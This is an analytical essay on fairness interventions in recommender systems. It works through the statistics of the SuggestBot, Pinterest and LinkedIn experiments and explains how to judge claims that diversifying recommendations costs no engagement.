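Keeping some editors on wholly unchanged lists would solve most of these problems. An early, tentative plan in the log was to assign each list, rather than each place in a list, to a group, which would have produced ordinary lists for comparison. But an editor annoyed by one list might have ignored the next, so keeping each editor in one group throughout would be better. An operator could give a fifth of editors ordinary lists and the rest mixed ones. Comparing the two groups of editors would measure the total effect on engagement, and comparing places within the mixed lists would help to explain it.

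### The appeal of the added articles

The experiment changed what editors worked on. Women were the subjects of 40.5% of the biographies editors chose from their lists, up from 28.8% in the same months of 2020 and 30.0% in 2021. The shares of chosen articles about the Global South and about important topics also rose.

For a decision about cost, it helps to set each group's share of edits against its share of recommendations. Divide the odds of one by the odds of the other:

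relative uptake = [edited share ÷ (1 − edited share)] ÷ [recommended share ÷ (1 − recommended share)]

For biographies, this odds ratio equals uptake for women divided by uptake for men. In 2021 it was (0.300 ÷ 0.700) ÷ (0.230 ÷ 0.770), or about 1.43.

| | Recommended, 2021 | Edited, 2021 | Relative uptake, 2021 | Recommended, 2022 | Edited, 2022 | Relative uptake, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
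| Women, among biographies | 23.0% | 30.0% | 1.43 | 41.7% | 40.5% | 0.95 |
| Global South, among articles on one region | 27.7% | 22.3% | 0.75 | 30.9% | 29.3% | 0.93 |
| Important topics, among all articles | 9.7% | 7.5% | 0.75 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 0.68 |

Before the experiment, editors were much more likely to act on a suggested biography if it was about a woman. This pattern was not limited to 2021, since the ratio was 1.41 in 2020. The difference disappeared during the experiment. We would expect this if the software had already been suggesting the women's biographies that suited editors best, and then had to add others that suited them less.

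By a rough calculation, the women's biographies that SuggestBot added in 2022 were only about 60% as likely to attract an edit as men's, and less than half as likely as the women's biographies already on its lists. For every 100 biographies of men, SuggestBot recommended about 30 of women in 2021 and 72 in 2022, an increase of about 42. If the uptake of a man's biography counts as 1, the 72 women's biographies had a total uptake of about 68. Assuming the first 30 were still 1.43 times as likely as men's to be edited, they account for about 43 of that total, which leaves 25 for the 42 added biographies, or about 0.6 each.

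I don't put much weight on the 60%. It depends on the first 30 having kept their advantage, which no one can check, and some of the men's biographies in 2022 were less relevant than usual because they were controls. The randomised comparison, in which the odds for women's biographies were 11% lower than for unchanged articles, is a better guide to how much a replacement reduces engagement. In both calculations, however, the added biographies lacked the advantage that the old ones had.

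For Global South articles, relative uptake moved the other way, rising from 0.75 to 0.93. Their share of recommendations rose from 27.7% to 30.9%, which at the old rate would have brought their share of edits to about 25%, but it reached 29.3%. The ratios probably vary a good deal from year to year for reasons unrelated to the filter, so the gender figures call for caution too. The new articles may instead have suited editors better than the old ones, but it is hard to see why searching further down the pool would have that effect.

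The share of recommendations that were articles about the Global South rose only slightly because the controls excluded such articles from 3,181 places while the filter added them to 3,284. Without the controls, the same filter would have raised the share more.

The share of edits that went to important topics rose by half, but the number of those edits per recommendation rose by only about an eighth, because editors acted on fewer recommendations overall. In the autumn of 2021, editors acted on 2.0% of recommendations, and 7.5% of those were on important topics, or 1.5 per thousand recommendations. In 2022, they acted on 1.5%, and 11.4% of those were on important topics, or 1.7 per thousand. If general trends caused the drop in uptake, the experiment's own effect was larger than an eighth. Still, an operator who wants better articles should report the number of successes as well as the share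 on important topics.

Even a successful recommendation may lead to only minor edits. The 599 successful recommendations led to 1,090 edits, of which 68% changed a template, 32% changed the article's content, 24% its references and 23% its internal links. (One edit can do several of these.) SuggestBot's task labels are themselves templates. An editor who adds the missing sources and then removes the label has done what SuggestBot is meant to encourage, but an editor who only removes the label also counts as a success.

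### Whether discovery explains the result

Houtti and colleagues point to the discovery problem to explain why uptake didn't fall further. SuggestBot had treated what editors came across as a sign of what they liked. They compare this to the "filter bubble", where a recommender learns from choices that its own earlier recommendations shaped. They say uptake should have dropped significantly if editors were averse to underrepresented subjects.

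It is hard to infer an editor's preferences from their editing history. The team's notes on Wikimedia Phabricator give the example of an editor whose biographies are 40% about women. Only about a fifth of all biographies are about women, so this editor seems to prefer writing about them. But the editor may work on a field with more women in it and have no preference, or work on sport and have a strong one. The team couldn't find a good way to model this and considered using descriptive statistics instead.

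The results fit the discovery explanation but don't test it, because the experiment measured what people did with the articles SuggestBot showed them, not whether they would have found those articles anyway. The results also fit mild aversion, since the loss it caused might be too small for this experiment to detect. They fit indifference to the whole list too, since 98.5% of suggestions had no visible effect.

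A direct test would randomly withhold some of the articles SuggestBot chose and count how many the editor worked on anyway. Suppose editors work on 1.5% of women's biographies when SuggestBot shows them and 0.1% when it doesn't, while for men's biographies the figures are 1.7% and 0.6%. Showing a biography would then add 1.4 percentage points for women and 1.1 for men, so a place in the list would be better used on a woman's biography, even though editors act on those suggestions less often. The experiment on French Wikipedia included a comparison with articles suggested to nobody, but no one has made that comparison for women's and men's biographies on SuggestBot.

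### Consent, limits and replication

English Wikipedia has a rule that it is not a laboratory, and the researchers tried to disturb its editors as little as possible. A university ethics board approved the study. Each list of suggestions included a note about the experiment and a link to opt out, and the team watched SuggestBot's discussion page for complaints. Nobody complained there about the experiment, and one person opted out. This is mildly reassuring, although people who are bored by a list of suggestions tend to ignore it rather than complain or opt out.

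The researchers did not consult the community in advance, because telling editors what the experiment was about could have changed how they behaved. For a permanent change, they recommend consulting the community first and offering the new recommendations as a setting that editors control. That would be fairer to editors, but the experiment's results would not carry over directly, because editors who choose the setting are likely to be keener on the new recommendations than the average editor.

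The team simulated how much data they would need, estimated that collecting it would take about three months, and planned to check then whether they had enough lists. This was a sensible way to set the experiment's length, because stopping based on the amount of data avoids the bias that would come from stopping when the results look good.

The researchers acknowledge that the study covered only three broad kinds of content in one language edition. They also analyzed editors on average, so some may have welcomed the new articles while others disliked them. They suggest that future systems should diversify a person's recommendations only in ways that person has shown they tolerate. They had left a survey and interviews for a later project, so there is no record of what editors thought of the lists.

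SuggestBot's age is the most important limitation for other platforms. A modern recommender might predict people's interests much more accurately, and then replacing its first choices would reduce engagement more. Houtti and colleagues doubt this, because editors in their earlier regression preferred women's biographies even among the most relevant recommendations. But those recommendations also came from SuggestBot, so they are weak evidence about a system whose best suggestions are far better than its 800th, where the same filter could reduce engagement considerably.

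The researchers also don't expect steering to close the gaps. They think the benefits will level off as an operator asks for subjects further from what current editors know, and that Wikipedia will need a more varied group of editors. The planning notes make a similar point about individual recommendations, and favour connecting them to campaigns and edit-a-thons, events where groups of people work on a subject together.

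Nobody appears to have published a replication. The nearest later work, *Countering underproduction of peer produced goods*, found evidence that editors' choices shift with experience, using data on 9,054 account holders and more than 42 million edits. But the researchers observed what people chose to edit without changing anyone's recommendations, so the study cannot confirm or contradict the 2022 result.

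## How to judge a finding of no significant loss

Without a replication, an operator who wants to rely on the SuggestBot experiment has to work out how large a loss it could have missed. Houtti and colleagues found no significant difference in uptake between their equity articles and the unchanged ones. A difference is conventionally called significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A small experiment can miss a large loss because its results vary so much by chance. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned doctors that misreading non-significant results was a far greater problem than overrating significant but unimportant ones.

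### The losses SuggestBot could have missed

A confidence interval is more useful here than a verdict of "not significant". Houtti and colleagues published a coefficient and a *t*-statistic for each comparison, which is enough to calculate one. For women's biographies against unchanged articles:

standard error = −0.12 ÷ −0.80 = 0.15

interval for the coefficient = −0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.15 = −0.41 to 0.17

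interval for the odds ratio = *e*^−0.41 to *e*^0.17 = 0.66 to 1.19

When few recommendations succeed, an odds ratio is almost the same as a ratio of uptake rates. Uptake of the biographies of women could therefore have been anywhere from 34% lower to 19% higher than that of ordinary suggestions.

| Equity articles | Standard error | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.66 to 1.19 |
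| Global South | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.64 to 1.23 |
| Important topics | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.69 to 1.12 |

The interval for important topics looks too narrow, so one of the published figures is probably wrong. Editors acted on only 37 of the articles on those topics, so the standard error can't be much below 1 ÷ √37, or 0.16. A standard error of 0.17 would widen the interval to about 0.63 to 1.23.

The unadjusted odds for important topics were 29% lower than for recommendations outside the equity groups, with an interval from 49% lower to almost no difference. This difference is barely significant, but it makes a substantial loss quite plausible.

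The experiment also had little chance of detecting a loss as small as the one it estimated. If the true coefficient for women's biographies were −0.12, an experiment with this standard error would find a significant difference only about one time in eight. Uptake would have had to fall by about a third for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss.

### From one place to the whole list

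These figures describe the places that SuggestBot changed. An operator usually cares about the whole list:

change in total uptake = share of places replaced × change in uptake in those places

Suppose women's biographies make up a quarter of the recommendations. The best estimate, an 11% loss on those recommendations, would lower total uptake by about 3%. At the pessimistic end of the interval, a 34% loss would lower total uptake by about 8.5%, and at the other end total uptake would rise by about 5%. A service that normally gets 600 successes would lose about 17 of them on the best estimate and about 50 in the pessimistic case.

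In the experiment, the three kinds of equity article together made up about 26% of recommendations. They had 144 successes in 10,426 recommendations, which gives an odds ratio of 0.90 against everything else, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.08. At the low end of that interval, the loss for the whole list is about 7%. This estimate is slightly too low, because "everything else" includes the reduced-relevance controls, which probably did worse than ordinary suggestions.

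All of these conversions assume that uptake of the other articles doesn't change, which couldn't be checked with SuggestBot's comparisons within lists. If uptake falls by 11% in the new quarter of the list and by 5% in the other three-quarters, the total loss is 0.25 × 11% + 0.75 × 5%, or 6.5%. That is more than twice the 2.75% loss if uptake falls only in the new quarter.

### How many recommendations a better test needs

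*Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) gives a common rule of thumb for the size of each group:

*n* = 16σ² ÷ θ²

Here θ is the smallest effect that would matter in practice, and σ² is the variance of the outcome. The factor of 16 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, σ² is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its probability. With uptake of 1.5%, a 10% relative fall is 0.15 percentage points, so

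*n* = 16 × 0.015 × 0.985 ÷ 0.0015² ≈ 105,000

| Relative fall in uptake | Recommendations per group |
|---|---|
| 30% | 12,000 |
| 20% | 26,000 |
| 10% | 105,000 |
| 5% | 420,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires a sample four times as large. The SuggestBot experiment made about 40,000 recommendations in nearly four months. At that rate, filling two groups of 105,000 would take about 20 months, even if every recommendation belonged to one of the two groups.

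The formula also treats each recommendation as independent, although responses from the same editor tend to be alike. This matters most when an operator assigns whole editors to groups. The sample then has to grow by a factor of roughly

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of recommendations per editor and ρ is the correlation between responses from the same editor. SuggestBot's editors received about 142 recommendations each. A correlation of only 0.01 would raise the requirement from 105,000 per group to about 250,000. Few volunteer projects could run such an experiment, so an operator may have to decide with a wide interval.

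### Setting an acceptable loss in advance

A non-inferiority test starts with a margin, the largest loss considered acceptable. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) explains the procedure for new drugs. The researchers fix the margin before they see any data. They calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference, and the new treatment passes only if the interval excludes any loss larger than the margin. A noisy experiment has a wide interval and will usually fail this test, whereas in an ordinary significance test the noise makes a finding of no significant loss more likely.

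For a fairness rule, one way to choose the margin is to decide how much engagement the equity gain is worth. A thousand ordinary SuggestBot places produce about 15 edited articles. If women's biographies have 11% lower uptake, a thousand places filled with them produce about 13.4, so the operator loses one success for every eight women's biographies that editors work on. At the pessimistic end of the interval, it loses one for every two. (Both prices are somewhat too low if some of the replaced articles were already about women.)

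Suppose the operator would accept losing one success for every four gained on underrepresented content. That means tolerating 20% lower uptake in the recommendation slots where content was replaced, so the lower end of the odds ratio's interval has to be above about 0.80. SuggestBot's result for gender would fail this test because its lower end is 0.66.

The rule of thumb gives about 26,000 recommendations per group for this margin, but only if the true loss is zero. An operator who expects a loss of 11% needs about 130,000 per group, because the experiment has to distinguish 11% from 20%, a gap of nine points. Fairness rules usually cause some loss, so an experiment planned for a true loss of zero will often be too small.

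The European Medicines Agency warns against choosing a margin just because a feasible trial could meet it. If no feasible trial can rule out an important loss, researchers should say so. The agency also discourages setting or changing a margin after the results are in. Houtti and colleagues set no margin for SuggestBot, so a reader who picks one now can reach either conclusion. For a list with a quarter of its places changed, the pessimistic loss of 8.5% is within a 10% margin but exceeds a 5% one.

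The agency accepts that another benefit, such as fewer side effects, may justify a modest loss of effectiveness, but it doesn't let researchers widen the margin beforehand by assuming such a benefit. This seems slightly too strict for recommenders, because a filter for women's biographies will certainly put more of them on the list. But the filter may not lead people to do more work on those biographies, so an operator who justifies its margin by that extra work should measure it in the same experiment.

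Even a non-inferiority test can be misleading if the experiment is insensitive. Suppose a third of the 1.5% of suggested articles that get edited would have been edited without the suggestion. A 12% fall in the edits that suggestions caused would then appear as a fall of only 8%. Researchers can check a drug trial's sensitivity by including a placebo group. SuggestBot could similarly include a small group of random articles, which in 2007 attracted about a quarter as much editing as personalised ones. About 1,900 random articles should be enough to show such a large drop. If the experiment missed it, readers shouldn't trust its failure to find a smaller one.

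### Weighing the expected loss

Large platforms often skip non-inferiority tests because they need so much data. Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutral Is Not Free*, describe the usual substitute, which is to launch a change if the confidence interval contains zero. This rule is easiest to pass when data are scarce, and with enough data it blocks changes whose cost is trivial. Working at Meta, they propose calculating the expected loss instead:

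expected loss = *s* × φ(*m* ÷ *s*) − *m* × Φ(−*m* ÷ *s*)

Here *m* is the estimated effect, *s* is its standard error, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The formula multiplies the chance of harm by the average harm when harm occurs, so a noisier estimate makes a change harder to launch.

For a list that gives a quarter of its places to women's biographies, the estimated change in total uptake, *m*, is −3% and its standard error, *s*, is 3.75%. The chance of some loss is about 79%, and the expected loss is about 3.5% of total uptake. The expected loss is larger than the best estimate of 3% because it counts possible gains as zero. The calculation assumes that every effect size was equally likely before the experiment, but results from similar experiments could justify a different assumption.

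Alcain and colleagues found that blocking changes with an expected loss above 1% matched all 17 past decisions by an expert committee. Only three of those decisions were to block, so this is weak evidence for the 1% threshold. The changes were also technical, such as software migrations. An operator might reasonably accept a larger loss for a fairness rule, and can still use the formula to calculate the expected loss.

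### One-sided tests and many outcomes

A 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so a non-inferiority test based on it is a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. Some researchers use a one-sided 5% level, which corresponds to a 90% interval. For SuggestBot's gender group, switching to the 90% interval changes the pessimistic loss from 34% to 31%. A one-sided test for an *improvement* is a much worse problem. It can only detect a rise, so the result will be "not significant" however far engagement falls.

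*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify combines several tests. At least one outcome must improve significantly, and every "guardrail" outcome, such as podcast listening, must pass a non-inferiority test, which checks that any loss is smaller than a set margin. A separate test checks for significant deterioration, and a change can fail it even after passing the non-inferiority test. For example, if the confidence interval for a loss runs from 1% to 3% and the margin is 5%, the loss is within the margin but statistically significant.

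Spotify's rule would reject that change. This makes sense for a feature that nobody expects to reduce engagement, but with enough users it would reject almost any fairness rule that causes a small true loss. An operator that has already decided to accept a loss of up to 5% should report the deterioration but base its decision on that margin.

Testing several outcomes also makes a harmless change less likely to pass every test. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it passes all ten only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore raise the power of each test without changing its significance level. For an 80% chance of passing all ten, each test needs 98% power, which roughly doubles the required sample.

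The more familiar correction for multiple tests lowers the *p*-value threshold for significance to avoid false discoveries. When researchers apply it to tests for harm, it makes harm harder to detect. With ten outcomes, the Bonferroni correction raises the absolute value of *t* needed for significance from about 2 to 2.8, so a loss with a *t*-statistic of −2.5 is no longer significant. The uncorrected intervals are therefore also useful for judging whether engagement fell.

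### Harm that the measure misses

A study can measure an outcome precisely and still measure the wrong one. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report a common view among the platform staff they brought together that active engagement, such as saving a post or following its creator, predicts continued use of a service better than clicks do. A study that finds no loss of clicks could therefore miss a drop in saves. A fall in clicks can also be harmless. When YouTube began optimising for watch time as well as clicks in 2012, clicks dropped at first but more people kept coming back.

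SuggestBot's measure has a similar weakness, because removing a label counts as much as rewriting an article. Suppose editors add text to half of the other articles they edit but to only a third of the women's biographies. Uptake could be identical while the number of articles with new text fell by a third. An operator could check for this by comparing article quality before and after the edits, or by counting edits that survive for a month.

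Early results can also mask later harm. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most agreed that the size of an effect commonly shifts after the first few days, as the novelty wears off. At Pinterest, notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Editors might likewise be curious about unfamiliar articles in their first new list but not in their fifth. Comparing early lists with later ones would show whether this happened, but 57 successes are too few to divide up.

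Effects on retention (whether people keep using a service) tend to grow over time. On social media, a ranking change takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its full size exponentially, a two-week test captures only about 29% of it, and a measured fall of 0.3% would eventually become a fall of about 1%. A short test therefore needs a tighter margin.

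Sigerson and colleagues found that effects seldom change direction over time. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The exceptions include changes to relevance or content quality, and a fairness rule changes relevance. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people at first searched more to finish the same task, then gradually came back less often. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months.

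A short test of a fairness rule could therefore overstate or understate the loss in engagement. The evidence on how often this happens is mostly the experts' judgement. Few long experiments show how a loss develops, because platforms tend to stop experiments with bad early results. People who leave are also easy to miss, as they were in SuggestBot's data.

### A checklist for published claims

1. Find the confidence interval, or calculate it from the coefficient and *t*-statistic. If neither is available, 2 ÷ √(successes in the smaller group) gives a rough minimum for the margin of error. With 100 successes, that is about 20% either way.
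2. Check whether the loss applies to each replaced item or to everything a person saw. Convert it if necessary, and find out whether the experiment could detect a change in the response to other items.
3. Look for a margin that the researchers fixed before the results came in, with a reason other than convenience.
4. Make sure that people's recommendations really changed, and that the experiment could have detected a change known to be harmful.
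5. See which direction each test covered and whether a correction for multiple outcomes made losses harder to find.
6. Compare the outcome measured with the one that matters, such as saves, article quality or retention.
7. Check how long the experiment ran and what happened to people who stopped using the service.
8. Compare the pessimistic end of the interval with the measured equity gain, and decide whether the change would still be worth making.

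## Experiments in which engagement held: Pinterest and LinkedIn

In 2023, Pinterest, an app where people find and save pictures, ran an experiment that could show whether unfamiliar suggestions made people less likely to engage with the rest of a list. It gave each user either the usual recommendations or a more varied set for the whole test, so any harm to neighbouring suggestions would have lowered that user's total engagement. The SuggestBot experiment couldn't show this because nearly every editor received a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar suggestions.

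The latest and fullest account is *Designing Inclusive Platforms*, an anonymous 2025 paper. Its authors almost certainly include Madhav Kumar, Pedro Silva and Ashudeep Singh, because the three registered a trial with the same start date, design and number of users (*Inclusive Platform Design*, 2025). Kumar's CV also lists a 2023 working paper on the experiment, with A. Varmaraja as a fourth author. Silva and Singh had helped build Pinterest's system for varying skin tones, and Kumar had been a research consultant to the company since June 2022, so the study is close to a company's assessment of its own product.

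### A swap of two pictures in twenty

When someone clicks a picture, Pinterest's Related Pins page shows others that look like it. The company's software sorts pictures of people into four ranges of skin tone. Before the change, Related Pins counted skin tone as part of visual similarity, so someone who clicked a summer dress on a light-skinned model saw mostly light-skinned models.

The experiment changed recommendations of fashion pictures in the United States, Canada, Great Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand. It began on March 28, 2023 and ran for about four weeks. The data cover a random portion of the participants: 319,235 people with ordinary recommendations and 319,448 with the changed ones. For the second group, a determinantal point process balanced variety in skin tone against relevance. The share of lists with all four skin-tone ranges in the first 20 places tripled, and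 pictures in the two darker ranges were shown about 33% more often.

The main measure of engagement was the number of pictures each user saved from the first 20 results. The regression coefficient for total saves was 0.0046, with a standard error of 0.0197:

0.0046 ± 1.96 × 0.0197 = −0.034 to 0.043

The coefficients are on a log scale, where small values are close to percentages.

| Outcome | Change | 95% interval |
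|---|---|---|
| Total saves | +0.5% | −3.4% to +4.3% |
| Saves of pictures with darker skin tones | +15% | +9% to +21% |
| Evenness of saves across the four ranges (Shannon entropy) | +15% | +13% to +16% |

This result would pass a non-inferiority test with a 5% margin but fail one with a 3% margin, and nobody seems to have chosen a margin beforehand. Kumar and colleagues registered the trial in April 2025, two years after it ended, and their entry lists no minimum detectable effect. Kumar (2024) had already announced the findings in *Inclusive Recommendations*, for a talk in October 2024.

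The interval is wide for so many people because a few users save enormous numbers of pictures. The standard error implies that the standard deviation of saves was about eight times the average. Total saves would have had to fall by about 5.5% for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss. Pinterest could probably have measured the effect more precisely, since the analysis left out an undisclosed share of participants.

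The change was also mild. On an average list of 20 results, the number of pictures with lighter skin tones fell from 16 to 14, and the number with darker ones rose from 4 to 6. These look like two descriptions of the same swap, since the counts add up to 20 both before and after, although the paper says fans of lighter-skinned pictures experienced the first change and fans of darker-skinned pictures the second. The actual change may have been smaller than two pictures, because going from 4 to 6 would be a 50% rise, whereas impressions rose by 33%. An increase from about 4.4 to 5.8 would fit both the rounded counts and the 33% rise.

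If two of the 20 places in the list changed and the rest got as many saves as before, a 3.4% fall in total saves would mean a 34% fall in the places that changed. That happens to match the pessimistic figure for women's biographies on SuggestBot. Pinterest's experiment had more than 2,000 times as many people as SuggestBot's, but it provides no more information about how well a replacement item does. Its advantage is that it measured the whole list directly, including any effect on the other 18 pictures.

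The measure leaves out saves on Pinterest's other pages. However, the researchers also counted the days on which people came back and clicked a picture, and the clicks that led to at least one save. Neither count changed significantly.

The paper puts the rise in the share of users who saved pictures from all four ranges at 70% in its results and 53% in its closing discussion. The 70% is a change in the odds, from a logistic regression with a coefficient of 0.5365 (*e*^0.5365 is 1.71). The 53% is probably the coefficient itself, misread as a percentage. Because so few users saved pictures from all four ranges, the share also rose by roughly 70%. The regression's standard error and log-likelihood imply an increase from about 0.75% of users to about 1.3%, or about one extra user in 190.

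### Who saved more

The total was stable, but the effect differed between users. The researchers used the three months before the experiment to identify people who were in the top fifth on two measures: the variety of skin tones in the pictures they had seen, and the number of pictures showing darker skin tones they had saved relative to all the pictures they had seen. With the changed recommendations, these people saved about 11% more pictures in total. Everyone else saved slightly fewer, but that decrease was not statistically significant.

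The two effects have to average out to roughly the overall result. If the first group normally made a fifth of all saves, for example, everyone else must have saved about 2% less:

0.2 × 11% − 0.8 × 2.1% ≈ 0.5%

A platform with fewer such users could therefore see a small net loss from the same change.

The paper says that everyone outside the first group prefers lighter skin tones, which goes too far. The others include people who seldom save anything and people who would like to see darker skin tones but had rarely come across them, since only people who already had varied recommendations could reach the top fifth for variety. The second kind are in the same position as the World Cup editor. The 11% figure doesn't cover them, so it is evidence that people with a visible interest wanted more, and weaker evidence that a hidden interest exists.

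The public registration lists no subgroups, so the researchers may have tried other ways of dividing users first. They report that they checked this split and found no meaningful differences by gender, country or length of membership.

### Preference or visibility

People can only save what they see, so saves of pictures of people with darker skin might have risen just because Pinterest showed more of them. *Designing Inclusive Platforms* gives several reasons to think users also liked them.

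Pinterest users hid slightly fewer pictures, though the drop wasn't statistically significant. Hiding a picture takes one click, so a run of unwelcome pictures should have led to more hiding. The stable total engagement also suggests the new pictures weren't much worse than the ones they replaced, within the limits of the confidence interval.

A comparison by position is less helpful. When the researchers looked at each of the 20 places separately, saves of darker-skinned pictures still rose, which counts against the idea that they did better only because they had moved up the list. But the software also showed them more often, so saves would have risen even if users had chosen pictures at random.

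The paper also reports that users saved a larger share of the pictures showing darker skin that they saw. But its headline figures imply that saves per impression fell by about 14%, since impressions rose 33% and saves rose 15% (1.15 ÷ 1.33 = 0.86). Both could be true, because the researchers calculated the rate separately for each list. For instance, if a list with no pictures showing darker skin counts as a rate of zero, adding one of these pictures to more lists raises the average. The main text doesn't explain the difference.

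Going by the headline figures, the added pictures attracted a little under half as many saves per impression as the darker-skinned pictures users already saw (15 ÷ 33 = 0.45). SuggestBot's added biographies of women showed a similar drop. In both cases, the drop doesn't necessarily mean that anyone disliked what was added.

The researchers also compared the past save rates of the pictures in the two groups and found no significant difference. But Pinterest had chosen who saw each picture, so this comparison has the same weakness as the regression on SuggestBot's logs.

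So visibility probably explains much of the 15%, and preference explains some of it. An operator who only wants to know whether the change reduced engagement doesn't need to separate the two and can look at total saves, which would have fallen if people had ignored enough of the new pictures.

### After the launch

Pinterest gave the new recommendations to everyone in May 2023. The researchers then followed a new sample of about 800,000 users for nine months. Total saves per user stayed about the same as during the experiment. Saves remained more varied than before the launch, though less so than in the experiment's treatment group.

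By then, no users still had the old recommendations, so these figures have no comparison group. A steady average could hide a loss if something else, such as a better recommender or a different season, was raising engagement. The researchers sampled new people because those who stay for nine months tend to be unusually keen. But sampling people still using Pinterest also leaves out anyone who had left because of the change. The published charts have no numbers on their vertical axes, and the paper calls this analysis exploratory.

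The experiment provides better evidence against a short-lived effect. The researchers estimated the results separately for each week, and again by the number of days each person had participated. They found no sign that the effects faded or grew, although four weeks is too short to rule out a slow decline in how often people return.

### Body types

A second experiment added variety in body type. Pinterest (2023) announced the technology that September and said it had identified body types in over five billion images. The experiment randomly divided 838,304 users into two groups. Both groups saw the balanced mix of skin tones that Pinterest had already launched, and one also saw a more even mix of four body type ranges. With the more even mix, pictures in the two larger ranges got three times as many impressions.

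Total saves changed by +0.1%, with a 95% interval from −1.4% to +1.6%. This is the most precise result from Pinterest's tests, and it would pass a non-inferiority test with a 2% margin. It is also more impressive than the skin tone result because impressions of the underrepresented pictures rose much more in relative terms. However, the paper doesn't report how many places on each list changed. If pictures of larger bodies were very rare in the old results, tripling their number might still have left only a few.

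The control group already saw varied skin tones, so the experiment measured only the effect on engagement of adding a second change. Together, the two experiments' intervals are consistent with a combined loss of a few per cent, although neither experiment found a loss.

Saves of pictures the paper classes as showing diverse body types rose by about 68%, much less than impressions did. The paper also reports that more people saved pictures of all four body types. This increase is statistically significant, but the regression output implies that it comes from about 80 people in the control group and 174 in the treatment group. It shows that the new lists reached a few people with very broad tastes, but it provides almost no evidence about the other 838,000.

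### Where Pinterest looked for demand

Pinterest had been testing varied skin tones on other pages since 2020. *Representation Online Matters* reports experiments that ran for at least three weeks, most with a few million users in each group. The early experiments used a round-robin method, which takes pictures from each skin tone range in turn. In the table, "variety" is the share of lists that contained every skin tone range.

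| Page | Date | Variety | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | October 2020 | +250% | Rose |
| Related Products (shopping suggestions) | September to November 2020 | +270% | No significant change |
| First home page for new users | September 2021 | +650% | No significant change |

The paper gives no confidence intervals for these results, so readers can't tell how large a loss the tests could have missed. In spring 2022, Pinterest tested a determinantal point process against the round-robin method on Related Products. Variety fell slightly under the new method, but clicks and saves rose by more than 5%, and the share of users who bought something rose by 1.3%. Either the round-robin method had reduced engagement and the 2020 test missed it, or the new method also outperformed the original ranking.

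Pinterest chose these pages by looking at user research and at searches where people had added words for a skin tone. One 17-year-old complained that to see people of colour, "I have to physically type the word 'black'". The company did not do the same to established users' home feeds, because those users may expect their feeds to follow their own interests. Its results therefore come from pages where there were already signs of unmet demand.

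Substitution is also unusually easy in fashion. Someone looking for a summer dress can find the same cut and colour on a model with a different skin tone, which may be almost as useful as the original. An article about another country is a much bigger change for an editor who likes to write about their own.

### Gender balance in LinkedIn's recruiter search

Recruiters use LinkedIn to find people to hire, so worse search results could make them miss a good candidate. For three weeks in 2018, Geyik and colleagues gave a random half of LinkedIn Recruiter users search results balanced by gender. Each balanced list aimed to match the shares of women and men among everyone who met the recruiter's criteria. The other half saw candidates in the order of the model's scores. Hundreds of thousands of recruiters took part.

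| Measure | Ordinary ranking | Balanced ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew of the worse-off gender, first 100 places | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent to candidates | – | Within 1% of ordinary ranking |
| Messages that candidates accepted | – | Within 1% of ordinary ranking |

A search counted as representative only if each gender met its minimum at every position, so a single late placement could make it fail. The jump from 33% to 95% therefore makes the change look larger than it was. A skew of −0.259 means the worse-off gender had about 77% of its target share, and −0.011 means about 99%. If women made up 40% of the qualified candidates for a search, they would go from about 31 of the first 100 places to about 40, a change in roughly one place in eleven, much like Pinterest's.

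Both business measures had a *p*-value above 0.5, and LinkedIn later gave the balanced ranking to all its recruiters. But "within 1%" describes the estimates, and Geyik and colleagues gave no confidence intervals. If the estimate for accepted messages was a 1% fall, a *p*-value above 0.5 would mean a standard error of at least 1.5%, and the 95% confidence interval would extend to a loss of at least 3.9%. If the estimate was closer to zero, the interval could be narrower or wider, and the published figures don't show which.

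The number of messages sent may also be a poor measure of how useful a list is. A recruiter who needs to contact 30 people for a job will probably do so even if the list gets slightly worse. Accepted messages are more informative, because unsuitable or uninterested candidates are less likely to reply favourably. Neither measure shows how many people companies hired, or whether recruiters renewed their subscriptions. The results also don't show whether women received more messages, which was presumably one of the aims.

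The small effect on engagement is still believable, because every candidate on the list, including the replacements, had already met the recruiter's criteria. LinkedIn also based its target on that pool of qualified candidates. A target of 50% women in every field would have required the software to choose candidates from much further down the ranking in some fields.

### The outside audit

In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2026) checked LinkedIn's rankings without the company's help. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran 78 searches from New York and collected about 26,000 candidates. Some searches were for a job title, such as "pharmacist", and others used detailed criteria that an AI model had drawn from real job adverts. They inferred each candidate's gender from their first name, and these labels agreed with manual ones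 95% of the time.

They conclude that LinkedIn underrepresented minority groups near the top of many rankings. The pattern is fairly clear for gender. In nearly all of the detailed searches, women had less than their share of the first 25 places, which make up the first page, but the gap mostly disappeared by about the 75th place. The results for race were mixed, and the race labels were much less reliable.

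The auditors also calculated the average skew of the worse-off gender to compare it with the −0.011 that LinkedIn reported. The last column below gives the expected value if software randomly shuffled a large pool of candidates, 40% of them women.

| Places counted | Audit | 95% interval | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 25 | −0.360 | −0.418 to −0.302 | −0.19 |
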